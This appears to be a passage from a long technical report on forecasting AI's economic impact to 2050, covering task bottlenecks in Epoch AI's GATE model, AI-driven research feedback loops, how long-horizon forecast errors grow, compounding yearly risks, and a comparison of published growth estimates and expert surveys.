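The most important argument against explosive growth is that bottlenecks would prevent it. If AI writes building plans in seconds but people still lay the bricks, houses don't get built much faster. The economist Charles Jones calls tasks like bricklaying weak links. As AI makes everything else cheap, a growing share of spending goes to the tasks it can't do, and those tasks limit growth.

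GATE includes a version of this. It combines the amounts of work done on all tasks, $T_i$, into total labour:

$$T=\left(\int_0^1 T_i^{\rho}\,di\right)^{1/\rho}$$

The parameter $\rho$ is negative, which makes the tasks complements, and a more negative value means stronger bottlenecks. Epoch AI sets $\rho$ to −0.65 by default and allows values from −5 to −0.2.

Now suppose AI does a share $f$ of tasks in unlimited amounts, at no cost. In an ordinary sum, total labour would be infinite. Here the automated tasks simply stop being a constraint, and the remaining ones set a ceiling. If people stay in their old tasks and the stock of buildings and machines doesn't change, output rises by a factor of

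$$(1-f)^{0.65/\rho}$$

The 0.65 is labour's weight in production. At the default $\rho$, the formula reduces to $1/(1-f)$, so automating half of all tasks can at most double output. If people move to the tasks that remain, the limit is higher.

| Tasks automated | Default bottlenecks, people stay | Default bottlenecks, people move | Strong bottlenecks ($\rho=-5$), people stay | Strong bottlenecks ($\rho=-5$), people move |
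|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | ×1.4 | ×1.8 | ×1.05 | ×1.3 |
| 50% | ×2 | ×3.1 | ×1.09 | ×1.7 |
| 90% | ×10 | ×45 | ×1.3 | ×6 |
| 99% | ×100 | ×2,000 | ×1.8 | ×36 |

Defenders of explosive growth can accept this ceiling on output, but they argue that it rises as AI automates more tasks, and rises fastest as automation nears completion. With default bottlenecks, going from 90% of tasks automated to 99% multiplies the ceiling by at least ten. Growth then depends on how quickly AI automates the remaining tasks. Doubling output takes 7% growth a year over ten years, but less than 3% a year over 25.

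Epoch AI reports that bottlenecks much stronger than its default usually don't prevent rapid growth, but its test with all three add-ons keeps $\rho$ at the default. The table suggests that strong bottlenecks and workers who can't move hold back output much more together than either does alone. With both, automating 99% of tasks less than doubles output.

Benzell and Fradkin's more basic objection is that the formula treats every pair of tasks as equally substitutable. It uses the same number for washing and cutting hair, which go together, as for trimming a hedge and driving a bus, which have little to do with each other. A single average can hide a few tasks that everything else depends on. GATE also has only one consumer good, so it can't represent a housing shortage while software becomes almost free. Epoch AI acknowledges that modelling separate goods could make the bottlenecks stronger.

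The bottleneck argument seems decisive against 23% growth in 2027, because too much of the economy would have to change in too little time. It is much weaker for 2050, when it holds only if some important tasks stay beyond AI's reach for decades, because they are physically difficult, because regulation prevents their automation, or because people prefer human work. GATE can't provide evidence on this, because Epoch AI built it on the assumption that AI eventually automates everything.

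### When AI does the research

The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, models the feedback loop that Greenblatt found missing from GATE. In its model, research effort is the number of experiments researchers can run multiplied by their "research taste", meaning their skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. AI first takes over the coding, then improves research taste, and the resulting progress in software makes AI better still.

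More effort speeds up progress, but each advance makes the next one harder to find. Suppose every doubling of software efficiency multiplies research effort by $2^m$ and makes further progress $2^\beta$ times as hard. If computing power stays constant, and $d_n$ is the time that the $n$th doubling takes, then

$$d_{n+1}=2^{\beta-m}\,d_n$$

If $m$ is larger than $\beta$, each doubling is quicker than the last and growth accelerates. If they are equal, growth is steady. If $m$ is smaller, growth fades. In this table $\beta$ is 1 and the first doubling takes one year.

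| $m$ | Each doubling takes | Doublings after 5 years | After 10 years | After 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 7% less time | 5.9 | 16 | Infinite since year 15 |
| 1.0 | The same time | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 7% more time | 4.4 | 7.8 | 14.8 |

Changing one parameter by 0.1 turns steady growth into an explosion. After five years, the highest efficiency among the three paths is still less than three times the lowest. The accelerating path follows the same kind of curve as the model behind *AI 2027*, but here it results from two quantities that researchers can at least try to measure.

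GATE's numbers show how hard that measurement is. Epoch AI estimates that $\lambda$ is 0.4 when the input to software research is measured in labor, but lowers it to 0.14 when the input is money, because more spending partly raises costs. The 0.4 comes mainly from Stockfish, a chess program, because it had by far the best data. If doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, the 0.4 corresponds to $m$ and the 0.32 for $\phi$ to $\beta$. Growth then accelerates slightly, with each doubling taking about 5% less time than the last. But Epoch AI allows $\phi$ to range from 0.1 to 1, and growth slows if $\phi$ is above 0.4.

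No real process reaches infinity, and GATE by default limits software efficiency to 10,000 times its 2025 level, or about 13 doublings, although another passage in the paper gives the limit as 100,000 times. If progress ran at full speed up to the lower limit, the three paths in the table would reach it after about 9, 13 and 21 years, all before 2050.

Growth also doesn't have to fade when $m$ is below $\beta$, provided companies keep adding computing power. If training compute grows at rate $g_C$ and effort depends on effective compute, software efficiency eventually settles at

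$$g_S=\frac{m}{\beta-m}\,g_C$$

With $\beta$ at 1 and compute doubling every year, growth in software efficiency settles at one doubling a year if $m$ is 0.5, four if $m$ is 0.8 and nine if $m$ is 0.9. So even a modeller who is confident that $m$ is below the threshold needs to estimate how far below it is.

With settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of its authors, the model gives a 38% chance that improving research taste alone is enough for growth to accelerate. The median run takes five years to get from fully automated coding to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at almost every mental task. Lifland himself forecasts about two years, because he thinks the model leaves out some reasons for a faster takeoff.

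The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts fully automated coding 3 to 5 years later than the group's previous model, which was less than a year old. Much of the change came from lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated, a part of the feedback loop that people can already observe.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) finds that the original model's conclusions still hold when the model is greatly simplified. The date of 99% automation depends most on $\beta$ and on how quickly rising effective compute automates research tasks. In the simpler model, if compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates, AI does more than 99% of AI research and development by 2035, even without full automation, and research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high.

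METR estimates that software efficiency will have grown between a thousandfold and a hundred-millionfold by then, or 10 to 27 doublings. The simplification shows that the date doesn't depend on the original model's finer details, but the equations the two models share could still be wrong. METR considers the link between effective compute and the automation of real tasks one of the two main uncertainties.

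### How strong the research loop is now

A feedback loop requires AI's help to researchers to grow as AI improves. If AI makes every researcher 50% more productive and that figure stays fixed, progress speeds up once and then continues at the new pace. A single measurement of the speed-up, however large, therefore can't show whether $m$ is above $\beta$.

The best sign so far that something has changed is the 1.9-fold speed-up that METR found at Anthropic. On the generous assumption that feedback caused all of it, over one doubling of software efficiency that took a year, each doubling would take about half as long as the last, and efficiency would become infinite about two years after the first doubling began. If a one-time improvement in training caused the speed-up instead, the trend would be 1.9 times as steep but would not keep accelerating. The measurement is consistent with both explanations,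 and another year of data would do a lot to distinguish them.

Public models give less support for a strong loop, because their best scores on Epoch AI's index have barely outpaced the trend since 2024. Training compute has also been growing exponentially, and in the formula above, that growth is enough to keep software improving at a steady rate even when $m$ is below $\beta$. But the index may miss recent changes inside companies, because it only includes models the public can test.

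Naam's evidence of slower progress on real research work also suggests that AI is not close to automating research. If it were, it should be improving at that work at least as fast as on METR's tests. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed useful, which suggests the same thing. This was a failure of research taste, which has to improve in the AI Futures Project's model for growth to keep accelerating after AI has taken over the coding.

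AI probably speeds up AI research today, mostly through coding and other work that a computer can check. The evidence doesn't show that the speed-up grows fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. But the fading and accelerating paths in the table are hard to tell apart in their first few years, so a projection to 2050 should include values of $m$ above and below $\beta$.

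## How forecast errors grow over twenty-five years

Even if AI keeps improving at a steady average rate, a forecast of its level in 2050 can be far off. Unpredictable events speed up or slow progress along the way, and forecasters have only a few years of data from which to estimate the average rate. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) derive a formula for the combined error from these two sources and test it on the costs of 53 technologies.

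### Deriving the formula

On a logarithmic scale, the step from one year to the next is

$$y_{t+1} = y_t + \mu + n_{t+1}$$

$y$ is the logarithm of the quantity, $\mu$ is its trend growth and $n$ is the shock in that year. Shocks average zero and have a standard deviation of $K$, so about two thirds of them are within $K$ of zero. (This $K$ is not the adoption ceiling.) Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. Each year starts where the last one ended, and the quantity has no tendency to return to its old path.

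After $\tau$ years, the quantity has grown by $\mu\tau$ plus the sum of all the shocks. The forecaster knows neither the future shocks nor the true trend, so they take the average of the last $m$ yearly changes, $\hat\mu$, and forecast growth of $\hat\mu\tau$. Their error is

$$\tau(\mu-\hat\mu)+\sum_{i=1}^{\tau} n_{t+i}$$

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the variances of independent shocks add up, so $\tau$ future shocks contribute $\tau K^2$. An average of $m$ changes has a variance of $K^2/m$. Multiplying that average by $\tau$ multiplies its variance by $\tau^2$, so the misjudged trend contributes $\tau^2K^2/m$. Past shocks cause the error in the trend and future shocks cause the rest, which makes the two parts independent. The total variance is therefore

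$$K^2\left(\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

Good and bad years partly cancel, so the typical error from accumulated shocks grows only with the square root of time. The error from a misjudged trend has the same sign every year, so it grows in proportion to time. The two errors are equally large when the forecast horizon $\tau$ equals the length of the data record $m$, and the trend error is larger at longer horizons.

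Suppose $K$ is 0.2, so that in a typical year the quantity ends up within a factor of 1.22 of its trend value. The table shows one standard deviation of error as a factor by which the forecast may be too high or too low.

| Years ahead | Trend from 6 yearly changes | Trend from 50 yearly changes | Trend known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
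| 25 | 9.7 | 3.4 | 2.7 |

The amount of data makes almost no difference to the error one year ahead. After 25 years, a forecaster who estimated the trend from six yearly changes is off by about a factor of 10, and misjudging the trend accounts for 81% of the variance. With 50 yearly changes, it accounts for a third. A forecaster who knew the trend exactly would still be off by a factor of 2.7.

A 95% prediction interval is wider still. With six changes and a known $K$, it runs from about 1/90 of the forecast to about 90 times the forecast. If the forecaster has to estimate $K$ from the same six changes, the factor rises to about 350.

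The forecast in this model is a median, so the outcome is equally likely to be higher or lower. The mean outcome is much higher than the median, because an outcome ten times the forecast raises the mean far more than an outcome one-tenth of the forecast lowers it. In the six-change example, the mean is 13 times the median, so two people using the same model and data could publish numbers for 2050 that far apart if one reports the median and the other reports the mean.

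The forecast also depends on which six years of data the forecaster has. The average yearly change is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of years between them, so the other values have no effect on it. If the first value is unusually low, the 25-year forecast will be too steep.

### When shocks don't last

The usual way to extend a trend is to fit a straight line to the logarithms and treat every deviation from the line as temporary:

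$$y_t = y_0+\mu t+e_t$$

If a chip shortage slows progress in 2030, progress in this model returns to the old trend line in 2031, as if the industry had made up all the lost ground within a year. In a random walk, the industry resumes growing at the old rate from the lower level, as it did after the chip shortage in the toy model.

Shocks don't accumulate around a fixed trend line, so the intervals are much narrower than for a random walk. If 51 yearly values scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard regression formula gives a typical error of a factor of 1.25 after 25 years, compared with 3.4 for the random walk with the same length of data. With only seven yearly values, the fixed line gives a factor of about 3, nearly all of it from error in the slope, so misjudging the trend causes large errors in both models.

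Farmer and Lafond found that a random walk model predicted technology costs more accurately on average than a fixed trend, especially a few years ahead, but most of their data series were too short to test formally which model is right. Kwa and colleagues fit a fixed trend, a straight line, to METR's task horizons, so an interval around that line leaves out the possibility that a bad year permanently sets AI back.

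### Hindcasts on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond started with cost data on 66 technologies, from transistors and solar modules to milk and beer, and kept the 53 that had improved by a statistically significant amount. They then ran hindcasts, which are forecasts of past years made using only earlier data. For each technology, they took six years of costs, which give five yearly changes, and forecast every later year up to 20 years ahead. They repeated this, moving the starting point forward a year each time, and produced 6,391 forecasts in total.

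Errors for milk and computer memory aren't directly comparable, because memory prices are far more volatile. Farmer and Lafond therefore divided each error by the $K$ estimated for that technology. If the formula is right, the squares of these scaled errors should grow with the forecast horizon in the same way for all technologies.

The errors grew at about the predicted pace, roughly in proportion to $\tau+\tau^2/m$, but they were about twice as large as predicted at every horizon. This is probably because shocks are autocorrelated, meaning that if costs fall faster than usual one year, they tend to fall faster than usual the next year too. Farmer and Lafond accounted for this by letting a share $\theta$ of each year's shock carry over into the next. With $\theta$ at 0.63, the predicted errors matched the real ones well at horizons from one to 20 years.

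The value $\theta = 0.63$ was chosen because it best matched the forecast errors, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. Still, a single value had to fit 20 horizons, and it could have fitted none of them. Estimating $\theta$ separately for each technology gives an average of only about 0.25, too low to explain the size of the errors. The individual series are too short to show which value is closer to the truth. Some of the autocorrelation may also be an artifact of averaging prices over a year.

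Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, give a simple correction for autocorrelation when there are plenty of data and the horizon is long. The error variance is multiplied by

$$\frac{(1+\theta)^2}{1+\theta^2}$$

When $\theta$ is 0.63, this equals 1.9. In the example with $K=0.2$, Farmer and Lafond's full formula raises the 25-year factor from 3.4 to 5.3 when the trend is estimated from 50 yearly changes, and from about 10 to about 20 when it is estimated from six.

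A wide forecast interval can still leave little doubt about the direction of change. For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes, a price decline of about 10% a year and a $K$ of 0.15. They put the chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. The size of the fall was very uncertain, but 17 years of decline at that rate outweighs the shocks that usually accumulate over the same period.

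Lafond and colleagues tested whether knowing what drives an improvement makes forecasts more accurate. They used experience curves, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles, and gave the model the true future production figures. Its forecasts were still only slightly better than those made by extending the trend in time. Production to date usually grows along a smooth exponential, so knowing it adds little to knowing the date.

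Forecasting AI capability from computing power instead of time will probably lead to the same problem, because training compute has also grown exponentially. The extra equation helps if investment slows sharply, which a time trend can't account for.

### From costs to AI

A $K$ of 0.2 is probably much too low for the task horizon. Among the 53 technologies, those that improved faster had larger shocks. $K$ was 0.02 for milk, 0.15 for solar modules, 0.38 for computer memory and 0.83 for DNA sequencing, which improved fastest. On average, $K$ was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement on the logarithmic scale.

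If the task horizon doubles every 207 days, it grows by 1.22 a year on that scale, which would put $K$ at about 0.95. With six yearly changes, roughly what METR had from 2019 to 2025, one standard deviation after 25 years is a factor of almost 50,000, or nearly 16 doublings. The trend adds 44 doublings by 2050. This is a rough guess, because it extends the relationship well beyond the fastest technology in the data and applies it to a task horizon rather than a cost. The error would affect the forecast date of a threshold a few doublings away much less than the forecast level in 2050.

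The hindcasts are also relevant to the dispute over whether to measure AI's trend from 2019 or 2024. Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors shrank steadily as they increased the data from four yearly changes to 16, as they should if each technology has a stable trend. This favors using the longer METR series for a forecast to 2050, but only weakly, because the trend may have changed permanently in 2024.

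There are several reasons to expect larger errors for AI than for these technologies:

- Farmer and Lafond excluded 13 technologies that hadn't clearly improved over the full period, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which ones to exclude.
- The data come from published experience curves, and Lafond and colleagues warn that they aren't a representative sample. Many of the series are for chemicals.
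- A dollar per watt means the same thing in 1980 and 2010, apart from inflation. METR has already had to replace its tasks because AI systems outgrew them.
- The main test stops at 20 years. Only six of the 53 series are long enough for even one 25-year forecast, and every forecast more than 34 years ahead is about American milk.

The hindcasts also tended to slightly overestimate progress when forecasting more than about 11 years ahead, though few technologies have enough data to test this.

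### Average growth and the size of the economy

Economists usually forecast average growth over a period, not the size of the economy at the end of it. Dividing the error in the random walk by $\tau$ gives the error in average yearly growth, which has a variance of

$$K^2\left(\frac{1}{\tau}+\frac{1}{m}\right)$$

As the horizon gets longer, the error in the average annual growth rate gets smaller because good and bad years average out, but the error in the projected level gets larger.

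*An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2019) forecasts long-run growth using GDP per person in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. For the United States, its 67% prediction interval for average growth is 0.6% to 2.7% a year over the next 50 years and 0.7% to 2.6% over the next 100. The 100-year interval is slightly narrower, but compounding makes the range for GDP per person far wider, at 2 to 13 times the 2017 level after 100 years compared with 1.3 to 3.8 times after 50. There is a one-in-three chance that the outcome falls outside each range. For the world as a whole, the 100-year interval for growth is 1.1% to 3.0% a year.

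These intervals allow for drift in trend growth, which the random walk leaves out. *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions* (Müller and Watson, 2016) developed methods for this because a long forecast depends on slow movements that show up only a few times in the available data. If trend growth changes by a random amount each year, with a standard deviation of $s$, the drift adds about $s^2\tau^3/3$ to the error variance, because a change in the first year affects growth in every later year. In the example with $K=0.2$ and 50 yearly changes, an $s$ of only 0.02 raises the 25-year factor from 3.4 to about 7.

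Farmer and Lafond saw no sign of errors growing this fast in technology costs over 20 years. For GDP, Müller and colleagues found that their data contain very little information about how much trend growth varies over the long run. Their intervals therefore depend partly on how much variation they assumed before looking at the data, with more variation giving wider intervals. The choice of statistical method also affects the width. The 2020 paper *Long-term prediction intervals of economic time series* got wider intervals than Müller and Watson did, especially for GDP, by applying another method to the same kinds of US data.

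Müller and colleagues tested how often such intervals contain the outcome by repeating their forecasts as if it were 1977, 1987 and 1997. The 1977 forecasts were too optimistic about how individual countries would do relative to the global trend, and about half of the results fell in the lowest quarter of the predicted range. The later forecasts did reasonably well.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2024) reports a broader test on about 150 years of data from up to 18 countries. Lunsford and West made 68% intervals for average values over the next 10, 25 and 50 years, then checked how often the true average fell inside. The table covers variables that tend to return to a long-run average, such as GDP growth, inflation and population growth.

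| Horizon | Independent yearly changes | Each year's change partly carries over |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 50% | 70% |
| 25 years | 42% | 66% |
| 50 years | 27% | 54% |

These are medians, and a perfect method would score 68% everywhere. For GDP, treating yearly changes as independent means modeling the logarithm as a random walk with drift, as the formula above does. That model's intervals were too narrow, increasingly so at longer horizons. Letting part of each year's change carry over into the next made the 25-year intervals about one and a half times as wide, and they then contained the outcome about as often as they should.

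The poor scores come largely from variables with strong carry-over, such as inflation. For GDP and productivity growth, the simple model did about as well as the better ones at ten years. The 25-year results are also less reliable than they look, because Lunsford and West had at most four non-overlapping 25-year periods per country. None of their six models worked well at 50 years.

This ordinary uncertainty is large compared with some forecasts of AI's effect. Arnon's projected gain of 2.7% by 2050 adds about 0.1 percentage points a year to growth, while the 50-year interval for American growth is 2.1 points wide. If growth turned out half a point higher or lower than expected, nobody could tell from GDP alone whether Arnon had been right. Measuring adoption and labour savings directly would be a better test.

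GATE projects growth of more than 20% a year, which would be easy to detect because it lies far outside the historical intervals. The intervals don't rule it out, since no economy between 1900 and 2017 had AI systems that could do most of its work, but growth that fast would need a very unusual cause.

### Five factors multiplied together

A projection that multiplies several estimates has another source of error, even for a single year. Arnon's formula for the gain in TFP, for example, multiplies five numbers. Suppose each is uncertain by a factor of 1.5, meaning that the range within one standard deviation runs from two thirds of the estimate to one and a half times it.

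On a logarithmic scale, each factor has a standard deviation of $\ln 1.5$, or 0.405. If the errors are independent, their variances add, and the combined standard deviation is $\sqrt5\times0.405=0.91$, a factor of about 2.5. If all five errors are always in the same direction and proportion, the standard deviations add to 2.03, a factor of $1.5^5$, or 7.6.

Applied to Arnon's 2.7% for 2050, independent errors give a range of 1.1% to 6.7%. Errors that move together give 0.4% to 20%. (Labour's share is actually known much better than this, so both ranges are too wide for his formula.)

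The truth is usually in between. If every pair of errors has a correlation of $r$, the combined variance for $n$ equally uncertain factors is

$$n\sigma^2\left[1+(n-1)r\right]$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each logarithm. A modest correlation of 0.3 raises the combined factor from 2.5 to 3.8.

The inputs to an AI projection are likely to be somewhat positively correlated. If AI systems turn out more capable than the modeller expected, they can do more tasks, save more time on each task and attract more users. A modeller who draws each input separately in a Monte Carlo simulation assumes, perhaps without noticing, that the inputs are uncorrelated, so the range comes out too narrow however many times the simulation runs.

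Errors can also offset each other. A broad definition of adoption counts many people who use AI for only a few minutes a week, which lowers the average saving per user. Multiplying the 78% adoption figure from the Atlanta Fed survey by savings measured among heavy users therefore gives a result that is far too high. If both numbers came from the same group of users, an overestimate of adoption would tend to go with an underestimate of savings, and their product would be more reliable than either number alone.

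Errors are squared before they are added, which gives the most uncertain input a disproportionate weight. Suppose a projection multiplies five inputs, one uncertain by a factor of 3 and the other four by a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, the result is uncertain by a factor of 3.9. Learning the exact value of one of the four better-known inputs would reduce this only to 3.7, while learning the exact value of the most uncertain one would reduce it to 2.2. Better data on exposure will therefore do little to narrow a projection if the main uncertainty is, say, how much labour AI will save in 2050.

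### Shares with a ceiling

The random walk formula can't apply to adoption for long, because a tenfold upward error on a 25% share would put it above 100%. Uncertainty about a bounded share grows at first, then shrinks until only the uncertainty about its ceiling remains.

Suppose 20% of firms use AI today and adoption follows a logistic curve. In the second column of the table below, the ceiling is 80%, and the speed $r$ is either 0.15 or 0.45 a year. In the third, the speed is 0.3, and the ceiling is either 60% or 90%. The last column compares the slow speed and low ceiling with the fast speed and high ceiling. All these numbers are invented.

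| Years ahead | Gap from speed (points) | Gap from ceiling (points) | Gap from both (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 28 | 9 | 35 |
| 10 | 29 | 22 | 45 |
| 15 | 19 | 28 | 40 |
| 25 | 5 | 30 | 33 |

Uncertainty about the speed of adoption affects forecasts most in the first decade and very little after 25 years, because by then even slow adopters have almost caught up. Uncertainty about the ceiling, the level at which adoption levels off, hardly matters at first but accounts for almost all the uncertainty at the end. A forecaster with a good estimate of the ceiling can therefore be more certain about adoption in 2050 than about adoption in 2036. Forecasters usually lack such an estimate, because the ceiling is hard to estimate from early adoption data.

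Random shocks also have less effect near the ceiling. If they act on $\ln\frac{A}{C-A}$, where $A$ is adoption and $C$ is the ceiling, a shock of 0.2 moves adoption by about 5% of the ceiling when adoption is at half the ceiling, but by only about 1% when it is at 95%.

The narrowing of the forecast range depends on adoption having a fixed ceiling. If the ceiling keeps rising as AI improves, uncertainty about it grows over time, and the range may not shrink until the ceiling reaches 100%. A limit on adoption also doesn't limit output, so two projections in which every firm uses AI in 2050 can still differ enormously in what those firms produce with it.

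### Small yearly risks

Some events, such as a war that destroyed most of the world's advanced chip factories, could make the rest of a projection useless rather than just shift it up or down. A $K$ estimated from a few calm years doesn't account for such events, so a modeller has to add their risk separately.

If an event has a chance $f$ of happening in any year, the chance of avoiding it for a year is $1-f$, and the chance of avoiding it for $T$ years is $(1-f)^T$. The chance that it happens at least once is therefore

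$$1-(1-f)^T$$

| Risk per year | Over 5 years | Over 10 years | Over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 22% |
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 40% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 72% |

A risk of 1% a year is easy to leave out of a five-year forecast, but over 25 years it compounds to 22%. With four independent risks of 1% a year each, the chance that at least one happens is 63%. A projection that leaves them all out may still usefully describe a world without disruptions, but that world is less likely than not.

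The risk can change over time. A risk of 5% a year for five years, and none after that, adds up to a 23% chance overall, almost the same as 1% a year for 25 years. But the early risk does more damage to a yearly projection because it can spoil 20 or more of the 25 years, while a constant risk is as likely to strike in the last year as in the first.

The yearly risk $f$ is usually unknown, and putting its average into the formula overstates the total risk. Suppose $f$ is equally likely to be 0.2% or 5%. The average, 2.6%, gives a total of 48% over 25 years. The low value gives 5% and the high value 72%, so the correct total is the average of those two results, 39%. Each year without the event also makes the low value more likely. After ten such years, the chance that $f$ is 5% has fallen from 50% to 38%, so the forecaster should lower their estimate for the remaining 15 years but still take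 the risk seriously.

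## Why forecasts for 2050 differ

Forecasters with the same data can disagree about 2050 because they make different assumptions about future AI systems and how the economy will respond to them. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 published estimates of how much AI adds to yearly growth, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points.

### Ten estimates in the same units

The figures on that list aren't directly comparable. Some are for TFP, some for output per worker and some for GDP. Most are additions to growth, but the two highest, 18% and 30%, are total growth rates, so comparing them with the others means first subtracting ordinary growth of 2% or 3%.

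TFP gains also need converting before they can be compared with gains in output per worker. When firms become more productive, new equipment becomes more profitable, so they buy more of it and output per worker rises further. Aghion and Bunel estimate that the long-run gain in output per worker is about 1.5 times the gain in TFP. The OECD's estimates for the two measures have nearly the same ratio.

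The table converts ten of the estimates to output per worker. Five are from Acemoglu, Arnon, GATE, the OECD, and Aghion and Bunel. The others are from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the European Central Bank (ECB), the investment bank Goldman Sachs, and two studies co-written by the economist Anton Korinek, one with Baily and Brynjolfsson and one with Suh. The last column shows how much ten years at each rate would add.

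| Study | AI it assumes | Points added to yearly growth | Extra output after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Affects 4.6% of tasks | 0.1 | 1% |
| Arnon | Generative AI that slowly improves | 0.2 | 2% |
| IMF (Europe) | Acemoglu's method | 0.3 | 3% |
| ECB (euro area) | Acemoglu's method | 0.4 | 4% |
| OECD (countries such as the US and UK) | Helps with exposed tasks, spreads at various speeds | 0.4 to 1.3 | 4% to 14% |
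| Aghion and Bunel | Acemoglu's method with higher inputs | 1.0 | 11% |
| Goldman Sachs (US) | Replaces up to a quarter of current work | 1.5 | 16% |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | Makes office work 30% more productive and speeds up innovation | 2.7 | 30% |
| Korinek and Suh | Does all work within 20 years | 16 | Economy 4 times as large |
| GATE (world) | Eventually does all work | 27 | Economy 10 times as large |

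The last two rows are growth rates the models reach at some point, not averages over the next ten years. Arnon himself uses the same figure for productivity and GDP, so the conversion raises his gain by 2035 from 1.5% to about 2%.

Mixing up productivity measures can change a result a lot. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) assumed that AI adds 1.5 points a year to productivity growth, based partly on the Goldman Sachs study. Goldman's figure was for output per worker, but the BIS appears to have put it into its model as growth in total factor productivity. The model then added investment and spillovers between industries, and GDP ended up almost 30% higher after ten years, compared with the 16% implied by Goldman's figure.

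The ten rows also aren't independent. Four use Acemoglu's method with different inputs, and Arnon's uses a similar one, so an error in the method would affect half the table.

### What separates the estimates

The forecasts differ mostly because economists had different AI systems in mind. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, high estimates assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. Low estimates consider only recent systems such as GPT-4, and assume that slow adoption and limited demand hold back the gains. The paper uses this literature to draw five paths for world GDP per person from 2025 to 2050, including one that ends in human extinction.

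Korinek co-wrote two studies that illustrate how much growth forecasts depend on what AI is assumed to do. Growth rises by less than 3 percentage points in the study where AI helps office workers, and by 16 in the one where it replaces workers entirely. The second study also has a scenario in which some tasks always stay too complex for AI, so the assumption about AI changes the result even within one set of equations. The speed of automation matters much less for the eventual growth rate. If full automation takes five years instead of 20, output eventually grows by about 19% a year instead of 18%.

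The economists further down the table disagree about whether AI speeds up innovation. Baily and his co-authors project that AI will raise output once, by 18% over ten years, and also add a percentage point to annual growth from the start. The one-off gain is larger at first, but the extra growth overtakes it after about 17 years and would add 28% to output by 2050.

Most of these studies stop after ten years, so extending them to 2050 requires an assumption about whether the gains continue. If Goldman's gain ends after ten years, the economy in 2050 is 16% larger than it would be without AI. If it continues for 25 years, the economy is 45% larger. Goldman's ten years begin only after widespread adoption, which in earlier productivity booms came about 20 years after the breakthrough. If the same lag follows ChatGPT's release in 2022, the ten years would run from 2042 to 2052.

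Some studies estimate AI's effect from earlier technologies, so their results depend on which technology they choose. Aghion and Bunel get 0.8 points a year from the computer boom of the late 1990s and 1.3 from electricity in the 1920s. According to *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, published estimates tend to be conservative because the historical data mostly treat AI as part of information technology. That is a fair criticism if AI turns out to do things computers never did, but modellers can't use it to work out how much to add to their estimates.

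The expected date of full automation depends on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would outperform people at every task was 2047. Their median for the full automation of labour was 2116, down from an earlier estimate of 2164. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains that AI must be able to do the work and firms must also deploy it before labour is fully automated, though the wording of the two questions may account for part of the gap. The date a modeller chooses therefore determines whether a projection has full automation in place by 2050 or 66 years later.

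### The Karger survey

Each economist who publishes an estimate makes assumptions about both how capable AI will become and how it will affect the economy, so differences between estimates mix disagreements about the two. The survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by Karger and colleagues (March 2026), separates these disagreements by asking all respondents about the same three levels of AI capability.

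The sample has 69 economists, 27 people from the AI industry, 25 AI policy researchers, 401 members of the American public and 38 superforecasters, who are people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average. Only about 3% of the experts Karger and colleagues contacted finished it. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those invited, so the results give more weight to the underrepresented groups.

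The questions cover the United States in 2030 and 2050. For growth, "2050" means the average for 2045 to 2049. Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, and it was 62.6% at the start of 2025. Respondents first gave their overall forecast, then one for each of three scenarios describing what AI can do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It does half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
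- **Moderate:** AI does almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It finishes years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

An ability counts only if AI can use it as cheaply and reliably as people do. The scenarios don't cover adoption, so a respondent could expect rapid progress and still assume that regulation or slow-moving firms would delay its effects. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13%, AI experts (industry and policy together) 16% and the public 18%.

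The next table shows median forecasts of yearly GDP growth. The ranges in brackets run from the median 10th percentile to the median 90th, so they show how unsure a typical respondent is. Karger and colleagues asked for ranges only for the overall forecast and the rapid scenario.

| Group | Year | Overall forecast | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2030 | 2.5% (1.0–4.0) | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% (1.2–5.5) |
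| AI experts | 2030 | 2.5% (1.2–4.4) | 2.3% | 3.0% | 3.7% (2.2–6.5) |
| Superforecasters | 2030 | 2.5% (1.0–4.0) | 2.2% | 2.6% | 3.7% (2.0–6.0) |
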